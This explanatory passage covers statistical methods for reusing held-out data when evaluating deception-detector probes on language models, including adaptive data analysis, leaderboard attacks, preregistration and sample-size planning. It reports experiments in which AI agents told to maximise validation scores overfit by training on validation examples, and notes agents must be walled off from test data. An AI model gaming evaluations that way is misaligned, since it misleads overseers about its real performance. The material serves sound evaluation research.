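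Dwork and colleagues developed an algorithm, Thresholdout, that lets a researcher reuse a held-out set by controlling what comes back from it. It works as follows:

1. The researcher explores the training set freely and proposes a function that gives each case a number from 0 to 1. For a detector, this could be 1 if it classifies the case correctly and 0 if it doesn't.
2. A program calculates the function's average on the training set and on the held-out set.
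3. If the averages are close, the researcher learns only that the training result holds up.
4. If they are far apart, the researcher receives a version of the held-out result with random noise added.

Suppose a detector classifies 60% of the training cases and 58% of the held-out cases correctly. The researcher learns only that the 60% is about right, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out cases. If the scores are 85% and 58%, the program may report the held-out score as 56% or 61%. The researcher learns that the detector overfits but doesn't get an exact score to improve on.

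The noise comes from differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics without revealing much about any one person in the data. Here, it keeps any single case from having much effect on the answers, so the researcher can't adapt a detector to that case's peculiarities. This protection holds over a series of tests, although each test weakens it.

With a held-out set of n cases, Thresholdout can answer a number of questions exponential in n, provided the number of overfitted hypotheses is at most proportional to n². Nakkiran and Błasiok point out that this limit on overfitted hypotheses is a serious one for a researcher whose hypotheses usually fail, since every failure releases some information. Thresholdout also checks averages over single cases, whereas the AUROC compares pairs of cases. Dwork and colleagues' other algorithm, SparseValidate, can answer any yes-or-no question about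 the held-out set, including "Is the AUROC at least 0.70?" It controls the error by counting how many sequences of answers are possible.

### The Ladder and the generic holdout

A leaderboard only needs to show who is ahead, so it doesn't have to reveal every submission's score. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt applied this idea in their 2015 Ladder mechanism, which publishes a new score only when a submission beats the previous best by a sufficient margin. If the best AUROC starts at 0.50 and each improvement must be at least 0.05, the leaderboard can change at most ten times, however many teams submit. This keeps the published history short, so the required test set size again grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions.

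Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, use a version that reveals even less. After each submission, the researcher learns only whether it beat the best so far. If there are at most T submissions, the first always counts as an improvement, so the jth improvement can follow

N = C(T − 1, j − 1)

different histories, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 50 submissions, there is one possible history for the first improvement and about 14 million for the seventh. With a test set of 5,000 cases and at most seven improvements, Bertran and colleagues calculate that every winning score is within 2.4 to 4.7 percentage points of the true value, with 95% confidence for all of them together. With 100 cases, the same formula gives margins of 17 to 33 points.

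Nakkiran and Błasiok's generic holdout better suits a researcher who wants to find one working detector. The researcher proposes hypotheses one at a time, learns only whether each passes, and stops after a few have passed. This allows exponentially many false hypotheses, compared with about n² for Thresholdout.

To see why this works, suppose the researcher never opens the held-out set, but assumes that each hypothesis fails and moves on to the next. The resulting list of hypotheses can't depend on the held-out cases. A researcher who tests each hypothesis and stops when one passes will follow the same list, but may stop earlier. The failures therefore give the researcher no way to adapt to the cases. Nakkiran and Błasiok recommend keeping another set of cases to calculate a p-value for the hypothesis that passes.

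### REUSE: an error budget for every possible history

The calculation is more complicated if the search continues after a success. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with REUSE, a method for AI systems that repeatedly modify themselves. In each round, a program proposes up to K changes to the current system. REUSE tests them all on the same fixed cases and adopts the best one that passes, if any. The program receives only this decision, without any scores or misclassified cases.

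To test a change, REUSE looks only at cases where the old and new systems have different results. If the new system succeeds on 18 cases where the old one fails, and fails on 6 where the old one succeeds, the p-value is the probability of at least 18 heads in 24 tosses of a fair coin, or about 0.011. The change passes if this is small enough for its share of the total error budget:

δ = α × wₜ × vₚ / [C(t − 1, p) × Kᵖ⁺¹]

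α is the permitted probability of any false success in the whole search, t is the current round, and p is the number of earlier successes. Those successes could have occurred in C(t − 1, p) different combinations of rounds, and each could have been any of K candidates. That makes C(t − 1, p) × Kᵖ possible histories, and the additional K covers the candidates in the current round. Sun and colleagues use the weights wₜ = 1/[t(t + 1)] and vₚ = 1/[(p + 1)(p + 2)]. Each set of weights adds up to 1 over an unlimited series, so the total error can't exceed α however long the search runs.

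With one candidate per round and one success before round 3, there are two possible histories, because the success could have come in round 1 or round 2. The share is 0.05 × 1/12 × 1/6 ÷ 2, or about 0.00035.

If a researcher tests one detector per round and stops at the first pass, the only possible history before any attempt is a series of failures. K is 1, p is always 0, and the third attempt gets 0.05 × 1/12 × 1/2, or about 0.002. The same way of dividing the budget works for testing whether an AUROC beats chance. The table gives the approximate AUROC that each attempt needs to pass with 50 cases per class.

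| Attempt | Share of the error budget | AUROC needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0125 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.0042 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.0021 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.00023 | 0.70 |

These shares are stricter than necessary. The factor of 1/2 leaves room for tests after a first success, which this researcher will never run. If they commit in advance to stopping at the first pass, they can set that weight to 1, which doubles the third attempt's share to 0.0042. If they also commit to at most three attempts, they can give each one a third of the 5%, which is the ordinary Bonferroni correction. It is valid here because there is only one possible history. REUSE itself gives the test only part of each share and uses the rest to calculate a minimum size for the improvement.

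The guarantee holds only if the researcher learns nothing except pass or fail. Reading even one misclassified text voids it, because the text could change the next hypothesis in ways that the formula doesn't count. Seeing the AUROC also voids it. The researcher in the example has done both, so applying a limit of 0.002 to the next detector wouldn't make the test valid.

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a forest cover dataset. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, proposed up to eight changes to a classifier in each of 200 rounds. The researchers ran this search 30 times and used 50,000 separate examples to estimate whether each adopted change was a real improvement. One comparison method, Best-of-K, adopted the change with the largest gain on the reused cases. Another, PACE-style, used a separate 5% test for each proposed change.

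| Method | False successes in 30 runs, n = 2,000 | Final gain in points, n = 2,000 | False successes in 30 runs, n = 10,000 | Final gain in points, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-K | 75 | 7.04 | 71 | 7.19 |
| PACE-style | 4 | 6.45 | 3 | 7.23 |
| Bonferroni | 0 | 2.35 | 0 | 6.90 |
| REUSE | 0 | 7.02 | 0 | 7.19 |

With 2,000 cases, about 19% of the changes that best-of-K adopted made no real improvement. These false successes did little harm to its final classifier, which was as good as the one from REUSE. They matter more for a detection hypothesis, where each success is a published claim.

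The plain Bonferroni correction also had no false successes, even though it doesn't account for adaptive choices. The experiment therefore doesn't show that counting histories was necessary to avoid errors in this search. REUSE's main advantage was finding far more of the real improvements with 2,000 cases, probably because it uses more of its error budget early. Bonferroni gives each of the 1,600 possible comparisons about 0.00003, whereas REUSE gives each of eight candidates in the first round about 0.0016.

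### SIREN: choosing on one part and scoring on another

REUSE controls false successes, but a researcher may instead want to know how well the whole process of tuning and choosing will perform on new data. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose SIREN for this purpose. The researcher finishes tuning, freezes a shortlist of K candidates, and takes a pool of evaluation cases that played no part in the tuning. SIREN repeatedly splits this pool into two parts. In each split, it uses one part to decide how much weight each candidate gets and the other to measure performance. The estimate for one split is

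Y = q₁T₁ + q₂T₂ + … + q_K T_K

where q is a candidate's weight from the first part and T is its score on the second. The final estimate averages Y over all splits. No case helps to choose a candidate and score it in the same split, which removes the winner's curse.

The weights come from a softmax function, so each is proportional to exp(S/τ), where S is the candidate's score on the first part. Suppose three detectors have accuracies of 0.70, 0.60 and 0.50 on the first part, and 0.60, 0.61 and 0.52 on the second. With τ = 1, the setting in Xu and colleagues' main experiments, the weights are 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30, and the estimate is 0.58, close to a plain average of the three second-part accuracies. A researcher who intends to deploy only the best detector needs a much smaller τ. With τ = 0.02, the first detector gets more than 99% of the weight and the estimate is 0.60.

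SIREN's confidence intervals rely on a large evaluation pool and a fixed shortlist. If the researcher adds a candidate after seeing the result, the pool is no longer separate from the tuning. SIREN can therefore give a valid score on fresh cases, but not on the 100 cases the researcher has already used.

### How much harm reuse does in practice

The theory describes the worst case, in which a researcher or program exploits every answer. Evidence from large benchmarks is much more reassuring. Bertran and colleagues summarise two influential 2019 papers. In the first, Recht and colleagues followed the original procedures to build new test sets for the image benchmarks CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Accuracy fell noticeably on the new sets, but improvements on the old ones largely carried over, which suggests that reuse wasn't the main cause of the fall. In the second, Roelofs and colleagues compared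 public and final rankings in more than 100 competitions on Kaggle, a data-science platform, and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

These results are more useful for ranking detectors than for checking whether a detector meets a fixed threshold. If every detector scores 0.08 lower on a new test set, their order stays the same, but one that scored 0.70 now scores 0.62 and misses a threshold of 0.70.

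Bertran and colleagues suggest that reusing a test set does little harm because successful machine-learning strategies are usually simple to describe. A researcher may look at hundreds of scores but end up with a short list of familiar choices, such as a network design and a training method. A description that short can't contain much information about the test set's quirks.

They tested this with AI agents based on Claude Opus, on eight datasets that included images, text and census data. One agent tried many approaches and saw a validation score after each. Another agent wrote a short description of each strategy that set a new record, and a fresh agent tried to reproduce the strategy from that description without access to the validation data. With descriptions of at most 32 tokens, the fresh agent came within 5% of the original or beat it for 38 of 41 strategies. When the first agent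 learned only whether each model beat the previous best, it did at least as well on separate test data as when it saw the full scores.

If this explanation is right, a short description shouldn't be enough to reproduce a high score that comes from exploiting specific validation cases. To test this, Bertran and colleagues gave agents the validation examples and told them to maximise the validation score whatever it took. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on separate data. The fresh agents, this time given 128-token descriptions, failed to reproduce any of these 38 results, as well as 6 of the 64 with less overfitting.

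This supports the explanation, although the exploitation was deliberately crude. Some agents trained on the validation examples. The experiment doesn't show how well the method would catch a human researcher who reads ten misclassified texts and makes a plausible change.

Allouah and Duchi show that the Ladder's guarantee weakens when a benchmark has many criteria. The Ladder assumes one score, and therefore one leader at a time, but many benchmarks now report several scores, such as one for each task, and users weigh them differently. A submission that sets no overall record may still be best under some weighting, so the board reveals new information far more often. The required sample size still grows with log k if the number of criteria is fixed, but it grows with √k, as in the general adaptive case, once the number of criteria is proportional to log k. The √k growth remains even if the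 board reveals only which model is approximately the best.

They demonstrated the problem by attacking four language-model benchmarks. Each submission was a "router", a random rule for deciding which of two models answers each question. The attacker kept the routers that seemed to help, based on the leaderboard's feedback, and combined them by majority vote, much like the averaged heads above. One form of feedback revealed the overall score only when it set a new record. The other revealed a router's scores on every task unless an earlier submission was at least as good on all tasks and better on one.

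With task scores, the final router ranked first on the reused cases but not on separate ones in 95.2% of trials. With only overall records, this happened in 48.5% of trials. The gap was widest on the HELM Lite benchmark, where the rates were 99.2% with task scores and 0.8% with only overall records. The final router did not rank first on the separate cases in any trial.

The attacks used up to 32,768 submissions and were designed only to exploit the leaderboard. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the same problem arises in ordinary development. Their results do show that a good record for single-score benchmarks doesn't guarantee a good record for benchmarks that report many scores.

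### Why small safety test sets are more exposed

The benchmarks that held up well had thousands of test cases, while many tests of deception detectors have a hundred or fewer. In the example of the 100 useless heads, the averaged detector scored 0.87 on 100 cases. On 10,000 cases, half of them deceptive, the same procedure would score about 0.54. Results on a smaller test set depend more on chance, so a researcher who uses them to make choices can inflate the score more.

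The compression argument also gives no guarantee for small sets of cases. For a 32-token description and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, Bertran and colleagues' general formula limits the gap between test accuracy and true accuracy to about 20 points with 5,000 cases. With 100 cases, the limit is more than 100 points, so it rules out nothing. They acknowledge that the formula is loose because it treats every string of tokens as equally likely. A short strategy may generalise much better than the formula guarantees, but a researcher with 100 cases needs new data to show this.

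Earlier work cited by Bertran and colleagues found that reuse does less harm when a task has many possible answers, as in ImageNet with its 1,000 classes. A deception detector chooses between only two, so reuse may do more harm. Researchers also tend to report results for each kind of deception, which is the richer feedback that Allouah and Duchi warn about. If the 50 deceptive cases contain ten of each of five kinds, every test gives five very noisy scores that researchers may tune the detector to fit.

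Safety researchers have good reason to read the cases their detector gets wrong, since a missed deception may reveal a new kind of risk. This makes the cases harder to keep secret than those in an image benchmark, where few people study individual test pictures.

### The leaderboard of Aletheia's Quest

Teams can now reuse evaluation data quickly, as they could in Aletheia's Quest, the 2026 lie-detection contest in which EleutherAI's probes often failed on held-out data. According to the announcement, Cadenza Labs and NDIF's *Aletheia's Quest* (2026), nine independent teams would create the data, and detectors would be ranked by their average AUROC on held-out test datasets. During the contest, teams also received scores on two validation datasets, Iris and Notus. They could submit a detector every 30 minutes, or up to 48 times a day.

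According to EleutherAI, two of its researchers and their coding agents produced and evaluated about 290 detector modules in roughly a month. Most of the team's leaderboard submissions tested specific ideas, and informative results on a single dataset guided the next version. This is an efficient way to develop a detector, but it turns the leaderboard cases into development data.

Information also passed between teams. In the first week, team yy reached a balanced accuracy of 0.90 without using the model's internal activations, compared with EleutherAI's 0.71. The organisers later disqualified the entry because it used a stronger judge model than the rules allowed, but EleutherAI had already decided to concentrate on the same general approach because of the score. A log of EleutherAI's own tests would therefore not include one of the results that most influenced its work.

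EleutherAI reached 0.82 during the second week, 0.87 by the end of that week after 26 submissions, and 0.89 in the third week. The organisers then changed the ranking measure to AUROC. EleutherAI's final AUROCs were 0.945 on the board that allowed access to activations and 0.926 on the board that didn't. On the last day, after a rapid series of small improvements, a team called SAIN overtook EleutherAI on both boards, with about 0.97 and 0.95.

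By then, the leaderboard had become a poor guide to which detector was better. EleutherAI found that two submissions whose leaderboard scores differed by a few thousandths could behave very differently on an unfamiliar kind of deception. Each dataset had 400 rows. If half were lies, the standard error at an AUROC of 0.945 would be about 0.012 for one dataset, and about 0.005 for an average over six combinations of model and dataset. Testing two detectors on the same rows can give a more precise estimate of the difference between them, but a few thousandths is still weak evidence that one is better.

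Overfitting was one reason, but Iris was also too easy. One of the organisers' baseline detectors had an average AUROC of 0.961 on it before the teams had tuned anything. Most of the room for improvement was on Notus, where the same baseline scored between 0.53 and 0.61.

EleutherAI responded by building its own collection of 28 test sets with 6,168 rows, covering many more kinds of deception than the leaderboard. But if a team uses such a collection to choose between detectors, the collection becomes another validation set.

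The organisers rightly kept a private test set for the final ranking. They had not announced the results when EleutherAI published its account, so it is unclear how much of the improvement on the leaderboard was real and whether SAIN's late lead will hold.

### Logging, retiring and sealing cases

The first step is to log every use of the evaluation cases. Each entry should give the date, the exact version of the detector, what the researcher saw (a verdict, a score or individual cases), and what they changed afterwards. The log should also cover tests by colleagues and coding agents, and any published results on the same cases that influenced the work.

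What the researcher saw determines whether they can use the cases again:

- If they saw only pass or fail, the cases can serve for further attempts under an error budget fixed in advance.
- If they saw an overall score, the safest choice is to retire the cases. A correction for all the scores they could have seen is valid but usually too strict to be useful.
- If they saw texts, labels or scores for individual cases, those cases now belong to the development data.

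The researcher can still use retired cases for exploration and for training a better detector.

To keep some cases sealed, the researcher can give them to someone who doesn't help choose detectors. That person runs each submitted detector and returns only the verdict. Nakkiran and Błasiok suggest that scientific journals could keep part of a dataset in a vault and check papers against it before publication. With coding agents, the researcher has to block direct access to the data, because an instruction not to look at it isn't enough. Bertran and colleagues kept the validation examples out of the agents' workspace, so agents could reach them only through a program that returned the permitted feedback.

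If the cases in a sealed set are also publicly available, a language model may have seen them during training. Bertran and colleagues note that this would bypass their restrictions on feedback. Cases written after the model's training cutoff are safer.

Testing on near-duplicates of old cases, or on cases built from the same templates, also counts as reuse. Suppose the researcher notices that the head fails on honest texts about rejected insurance claims because they contain apologies. The researcher adjusts the head, then makes 100 new cases by changing the names and amounts in the old prompts. The adjusted head will probably do better on these cases because they contain the same apologies. That improvement shows at most that the head works on those templates, and is little evidence that it detects deception in other settings.

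The researcher should group cases by template, source document and scenario before dividing the data, and keep each group within one set. If anyone choosing the next detector has read one case from a group, the whole group should move to the development data.

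## Designing the next declared experiment

The 100 held-out cases are now part of the development data, so the next declared test needs new ones. The researcher has to decide what question to investigate before anyone writes the new cases.

### Choosing the question

The researcher could run the same detector on more cases. The first test nearly ruled out a true AUROC of 0.70, so a larger sample is very unlikely to support the original claim, but it could test the much weaker claim that the head carries some signal. If the true AUROC is 0.58, the researcher needs about 220 cases per class for a 90% chance of showing that it is above 0.50.

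A changed detector could support a stronger claim, but the claim would apply only to that detector. If the researcher changes both the training data and the pooling and the new detector passes, they won't know which change helped. To find out, they would have to register a comparison of several versions on the same fresh cases.

The researcher could also test an explanation for the failure, such as the finance shortcut. This test needs only honest texts, since the explanation predicts that those about finance will score higher than the rest. Confirming that prediction wouldn't provide a working detector or prove that the topic caused the whole drop, but it could keep the researcher from building several more detectors with the same flaw.

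In the example, the researcher checks this explanation on the development data. Finance is much more common among the deceptive texts, and honest texts about finance score higher than other honest texts. The researcher therefore collects a new training set with the same share of finance texts in both classes, refits the direction for the same head and switches to maximum pooling. They then train repeatedly on some scenarios and test on the rest, which gives an AUROC of 0.74. Because this was the best of several versions, they expect about 0.70 when the next experiment tests the changed detector on fresh cases.

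### Cheap reruns and many free choices

According to Vaccaro, the risk that researchers will search for a favourable result depends on how much time and money another attempt takes and how many defensible choices they have. Psychologists have many choices, but each attempt requires more participants. A machine-learning benchmark is quick and cheap to rerun, but its test set and measure are usually fixed. In experiments on AI agents, another attempt takes seconds and costs pennies, and the researcher can vary the model, the prompt, the sampling settings, the treatment of refusals and the outcome measure. Testing a deception detector is similar if the researcher also writes the cases.

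To show how much these choices matter, Vaccaro tested whether language models are prone to anchoring, in which an initial number pulls later estimates towards it. The test had 2,430 configurations, which combined nine models, three system prompts, three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. Depending on the configuration, the estimates moved away from the anchor, didn't respond to it, or moved towards it more strongly than people's estimates usually do. A researcher could have picked three models that agreed and presented them as a robustness check.

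Horton and colleagues argued in 2023 that registration has little benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low cost makes registration more necessary, because cost no longer limits how long researchers can search for a favourable result. Horton and colleagues have a point where anyone can repeat the experiment on new cases for a dollar, since replication is a better check than registration there. But writing and labelling new deception scenarios is slow, so readers of a detector paper will rarely repeat its experiment on them.

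In Vaccaro's template, researchers specify in advance the choices they could otherwise make after seeing results: the exact model version, the sampling settings, the word-for-word prompts, the rules for refusals and malformed answers, the primary outcome, the statistical test and the decision rule. If a language model scores the answers, they also specify its version and prompt. If they plan to test robustness, they must list every variant beforehand and report them all. Pilot results may change the design, but only by a rule written in advance, such as switching to harder questions if accuracy exceeds 90%.

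Researchers using the template also report their history of pilot tests, because they could otherwise search widely and then register only the version that worked. Someone who tried fifteen prompts may have done nothing wrong, but readers should know about all fifteen. Vaccaro accepts that a dishonest researcher can still lie on the form.

### What to freeze

The template doesn't cover some choices in building a detector, such as the layer and the pooling. For each item, the table shows what a researcher could do if it were left open.

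| Item | What could happen if it stayed open |
|---|---|
| Model and version | The researcher switches to a version on which the detector happens to work, or a provider updates the model under the same name |
| Prompts | The researcher rewords them until the model lies in a way that the head picks up |
| Layer and component | The researcher searches all 1,024 heads again |
| Token pooling | The researcher tries the mean, the maximum and the last token and keeps the best |
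| Direction of effect | The researcher flips the sign and counts a low AUROC as a success |
| Training data | The researcher adds examples that resemble the test cases |
| Exclusions | The researcher drops cases that hurt the score |
| Label procedure | The researcher relabels only the cases that the detector ranked badly |
| Primary measure | The researcher reports whichever of several measures looks best |
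| Pass bar | The researcher decides afterwards that 0.61 is encouraging |
| Analysis code | The researcher settles ties and missing values in the detector's favour |
| Result that would count against the hypothesis | The researcher calls every failure inconclusive |

The researcher can also write the conclusions in advance. *Located but Not Releasable* (2026) prepared a claim for each possible outcome, including the failures. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) froze their held-out data files and layer choices along with their predictions, so they couldn't change the cases later.

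Some details of an experiment can't be decided until development is over, so Hofman and colleagues split their registration form into two parts. Before training, the researcher records the question, the data, the measures and the baselines. Before testing, they add the final model, any changes to the plan and whether they have already accessed the test data. Six doctoral students tried the form. When asked what they would do after a disappointing test result, three described steps that would use the test data again, so the form alone may not prevent reuse.

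Before freezing the code, the researcher should run it on simulated detectors that carry no signal. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, planned to score a pair of cases as correct if a probe got both right, and assumed that guessing would do this 25% of the time. But the two cases in a pair always had different correct answers. Simulated guesses that also always differed within a pair got both right half the time, and every such simulation passed the planned test. Sion replaced the rule before collecting the data.

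### Making fresh cases

Fresh cases need new scenarios, because a probe may handle new wording and still fail in a new situation. Kumar trained probes on plain answers and four writing styles, including pirate and formal academic. On four unseen styles, the probes reached average AUROCs of 0.979 and 0.983 for two sizes of Gemma 3. For the larger model, however, a probe trained on instructed lies scored only 0.460 on role-played deception and 0.147 on a benchmark where models contradict their own beliefs.

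It helps to group the cases into scenario families, each with its own situation and motive for lying, and to keep whole families out of development. For example, a coding agent might hide a failed test in one family, and an adviser might conceal a commission in another. Sion generated the development and test families separately and checked that no family, name or prompt appeared in both.

Both classes should also come from the same conditions, so that a detector can't succeed by recognising the prompt. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) describes a probe with AUROCs of 0.99 to 1.00 on a held-out dataset. The deception labels in that dataset almost exactly matched the condition that produced each response, so the scores can't show whether the probe detected deception or the condition.

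For the attention head, the researcher asks a colleague who hasn't seen the old cases to prepare the new ones after the registration:

1. The colleague writes 60 families of 20 prompts each. Every prompt gives the model a reason to hide a fact.
2. A program asks the model about each fact five times without the pressure and drops the prompt if the model gives fewer than four correct answers. A false answer to that prompt might otherwise be a mistake.
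3. The model answers each remaining prompt once. Two people who can't see the detector's scores label each answer deceptive, honest or unclear, and the colleague drops it if they disagree or find it unclear.
4. The colleague goes through the families in random order, keeps the first 40 with at least five answers of each kind, and takes the first five of each.
5. The researcher scores these 400 answers without their labels and hands over the scores. Only then does the colleague release the labels.

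All the answers come from prompts that encourage deception, so the presence of that pressure can't predict the label. But the result will apply only to situations in which the model lies only some of the time.

### Controls

A detector that reads activations is more useful if it beats a text-only baseline. Kumar used a classifier based on word frequencies and reported how far the probe's AUROC exceeded it. For the largest model, the gap was 0.522. Even a perfect detector can beat chance by only 0.5, but the gap was larger because the word classifier scored slightly below chance. The researcher should therefore compare the detector with the baseline's score or with 0.5, whichever is higher. Asking a model directly can also be a strong baseline. In *Confidently Deceptive*, probes read two models' activations while the models judged whether a response was deceptive. The probes had AUROCs of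 0.92 to 0.96 on the main datasets, and the models' stated verdicts reached 0.877 and 0.922.

A **dataset-only predictor** uses only the source of each case. It can score well above 0.5 if the two classes come from different mixtures of sources, as can a head that responds only to finance. In the new experiment, every family supplies five cases of each class, so a predictor that uses only the family scores exactly 0.5.

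**Shuffled labels.** The researcher repeats training and testing with shuffled labels, as in the permutation test. An average score well above 0.5 suggests an error, such as the same texts appearing in the training and test sets. Random directions are a harder control to beat because a direction chosen without labels can still separate the classes by luck. In *Confidently Deceptive*, the 95th percentile score was 0.53 to 0.54 for shuffled labels but 0.75 to 0.87 for random directions.

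The researcher also needs a **positive control**, a task on which the method should succeed, because otherwise a failure may only mean that the code is broken. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reproduced an earlier deception probe for Llama 3.3 70B to check its code before studying censored models. Sion required a probe to identify a simple label with at least 80% accuracy. The probe reached only 39.9%, so Sion treated the failure on the main question as inconclusive.

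Some controls depend on the task. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that scored 0.985 at identifying the correct answer to two-option questions. A lie on such a question always gives the wrong option, so the probe could find the right one by reading the model's answer and reversing it. Its score fell to chance when the researchers trained it on honest answers and tested it on concealed ones.

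Adding comparisons raises the false-positive rate if a detector needs to pass only one of them, but not if it has to pass them all. A useless detector passes at least one of four independent 5% tests about 19% of the time. Sion required a probe to beat all four baselines. This rule is safe against false positives, but a good detector with a 90% chance of passing each of four independent comparisons would pass them all only about 66% of the time.

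### How many cases

Even a detector with a true AUROC of 0.70 would miss the original pass bar half the time. This time, the researcher expects 0.70 but has to show only that the true value is above 0.60. For a one-sided 5% test with 90% power, meaning a 90% chance of passing if the expectation is right, the sample must satisfy

1.645 × SE₀ + 1.282 × SE₁ = 0.70 − 0.60

SE₀ is the standard error if the true AUROC is 0.60, and SE₁ is the standard error if it is 0.70. With n cases per class, Hanley and McNeil's formula gives SE₀ ≈ 0.398/√n and SE₁ ≈ 0.367/√n. The left side is 1.126/√n, so n is about 127, or 130 with a small margin. The same test needs about 530 cases per class if the true AUROC is only 0.65, but 54 are enough if it is 0.75.

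With 130 cases per class, the head has to score about 0.66 to show that its true AUROC is above 0.60. A score below about 0.65 would rule out a true AUROC of 0.70 at the same level of confidence. A score between about 0.65 and 0.66 would be inconclusive.

A researcher can also choose a sample size that gives a sufficiently precise confidence interval, rather than sufficient power, as in *Revisiting sample size planning for receiver operating characteristic studies* (2022). Estimating an AUROC of 0.70 to within 0.05, with 95% confidence, takes about 210 cases per class.

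Claims about false alarms need more honest cases. To claim a false-positive rate below 1% with 95% confidence, the researcher needs 299 independent honest cases with no false alarms, at a threshold fixed beforehand. If the true rate is 1%, the chance of no false alarms in n cases is 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at 299 cases. A plan that allows one false alarm needs 473 cases. A detector with a true rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 cases without a false alarm, and one with a rate of 0.1% has a 74% chance.

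### Why clustered cases count for less

These numbers assume independent cases, but cases from the same family have a lot in common. If the head misreads one answer about a hidden commission, it may misread the others too. *Unified and Simple Sample Size Calculations for Individual or Cluster Randomized Trials* (2025) describes the usual remedy, which is to multiply the sample size by a design effect. For families of equal size, the standard formula is

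design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of cases per family and ρ is the correlation between cases in the same family. Suppose 50 deceptive texts consist of ten variations on each of five prompts. If ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, and the 50 texts provide about as much information as nine independent ones, or as five if ρ is 1.

In the new experiment, the researcher draws five cases per class from each family. If ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 1.4, so the experiment needs 130 × 1.4 = 182 cases per class, or 37 families. With ten cases per class from each family, the design effect would be 1.9 and the experiment would need 247 cases per class. Adding families is therefore better than taking more cases from each one.

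The formula is only a guide for AUROCs. *Unified and Simple Sample Size Calculations* notes that there is no simple multiplier for the rank-sum statistic, on which the AUROC is based. Having both classes in every family helps, because anything that raises all the scores in a family partly cancels out. To calculate the final interval, the researcher should repeatedly resample whole families with replacement and recalculate the AUROC each time.

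The researcher can estimate ρ from the development data, but the estimate may be wrong. With 40 families, the power is about 79% instead of 90% if ρ is really 0.3. In a simulation in *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) with a target power of 80%, the power fell to 71.2% when the sample had only 80% of the required cases, or 5,700 in 57 clusters. A researcher can also check the power after collecting the data, provided they can't see the effect. *Wrong Design Intent Is Worse Than Never Conditioning* (2026) did this before calculating any p-value or the direction of any effect.

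### A series of honest attempts

Fresh cases prevent earlier results from biasing the next test, but each new test is another chance of a false positive. Suppose a researcher declares five useless detectors, one after another, and tests each on its own fresh cases at the 5% level. If each detector's true AUROC equals the null value, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. If the null value is 0.60, detectors with a true AUROC of 0.50 will almost never pass.

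The table compares four ways of handling five attempts, with 130 independent cases per class in each test.

| Approach | Chance of a false claim in five attempts | Chance that a detector with a true AUROC of 0.70 succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Test each at 5% | 23% | 90% |
| Split the error budget, 1% each | 4.9% | 72% |
| Require every pass to replicate | 1.2% | 81% |
| Test each at 5% and publish every attempt | 23% | 90% |

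To split the error budget equally, the researcher must choose the number of attempts in advance. If each test's share is 1%, it needs about 195 cases per class to restore power to 90%.

A replication requires another 130 cases per class, but only if the candidate passes the first experiment. If most candidates are useless, few will pass, so replication adds few cases on average. Someone else can also run the replication with their own code and scenarios, which may reveal bugs or faulty labels that a stricter threshold would miss.

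Publishing every attempt lets readers judge each success properly, though it doesn't reduce false positives. If a detector passes with a p-value of 0.04 after four failures, multiplying by the five attempts gives 0.20, which is weak evidence. A p-value of 0.0001 would still be convincing. Readers also need the full list to check that a researcher kept to an error budget. For a small team, the best choice is probably to replicate every pass and publish every attempt.

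Adding cases after a near miss also raises the false-positive rate. If the researcher tests the head on 130 cases per class, then doubles the sample and tests again after a failure, the rate rises from 5% to about 8%. A researcher who wants the option of a second test can register both tests at a significance level of about 3% each, which keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%.

Technical failures need a rule too, because a researcher could keep restarting a run until it gives a good result. In *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026), one run had failed repeatedly. Before the fifth attempt, the researchers committed to recording the result as missing if that attempt also failed, which it did.

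### Proving when the plan was made

Readers need a date for the plan that the researcher couldn't have changed. The Open Science Framework (OSF) provides one and keeps a fixed copy of the plan. The protocol for *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026) is on OSF in two dated parts, with a hash for every frozen file. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and it changes if even one character in the file changes. The researchers' program also would not collect data if anyone had modified it.

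A hash lets readers check that a file is unchanged, but it doesn't show when the file existed unless someone independent recorded the hash at the time. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) reports as a limitation that its freeze time is recorded only in a private repository. A public repository is better, but the date on a commit (a saved version of the files) comes from the researcher's computer, which could be set to any date, so readers need an outside record of when the commit became public. For *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026), the researchers published the frozen cases and code before the first model call of the main experiment, and a program checked them again before each stage.

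Even a reliable date doesn't prove that the researcher hadn't already seen the results. A test on stored activations takes minutes, so someone could easily run it before registering the prediction. They could also register several predictions privately and reveal only the successful one. Vaccaro's template asks researchers to confirm that data collection hasn't begun, but readers have to take their word for it. Results can also become visible too early by accident, as happened in *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn* (2026) despite independently dated records.

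The best protection is to register the plan before the test cases exist and to let someone else control the labels. In the example, the colleague starts writing the test cases after the registration and releases the labels only after receiving the scores. The researcher could then cheat only with the colleague's help. A public list of all the team's registered experiments would make it harder to hide the failed ones.

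### When to abandon the hypothesis

A researcher can always think of another version of a failed detector, so they should decide beforehand when to stop. Suppose they give a claim a 50% chance of being true at first, and their test passes a real signal 90% of the time and a useless one 5% of the time. The probability that the claim is true falls to about 10% after one failure and about 1% after a second failure on fresh cases.

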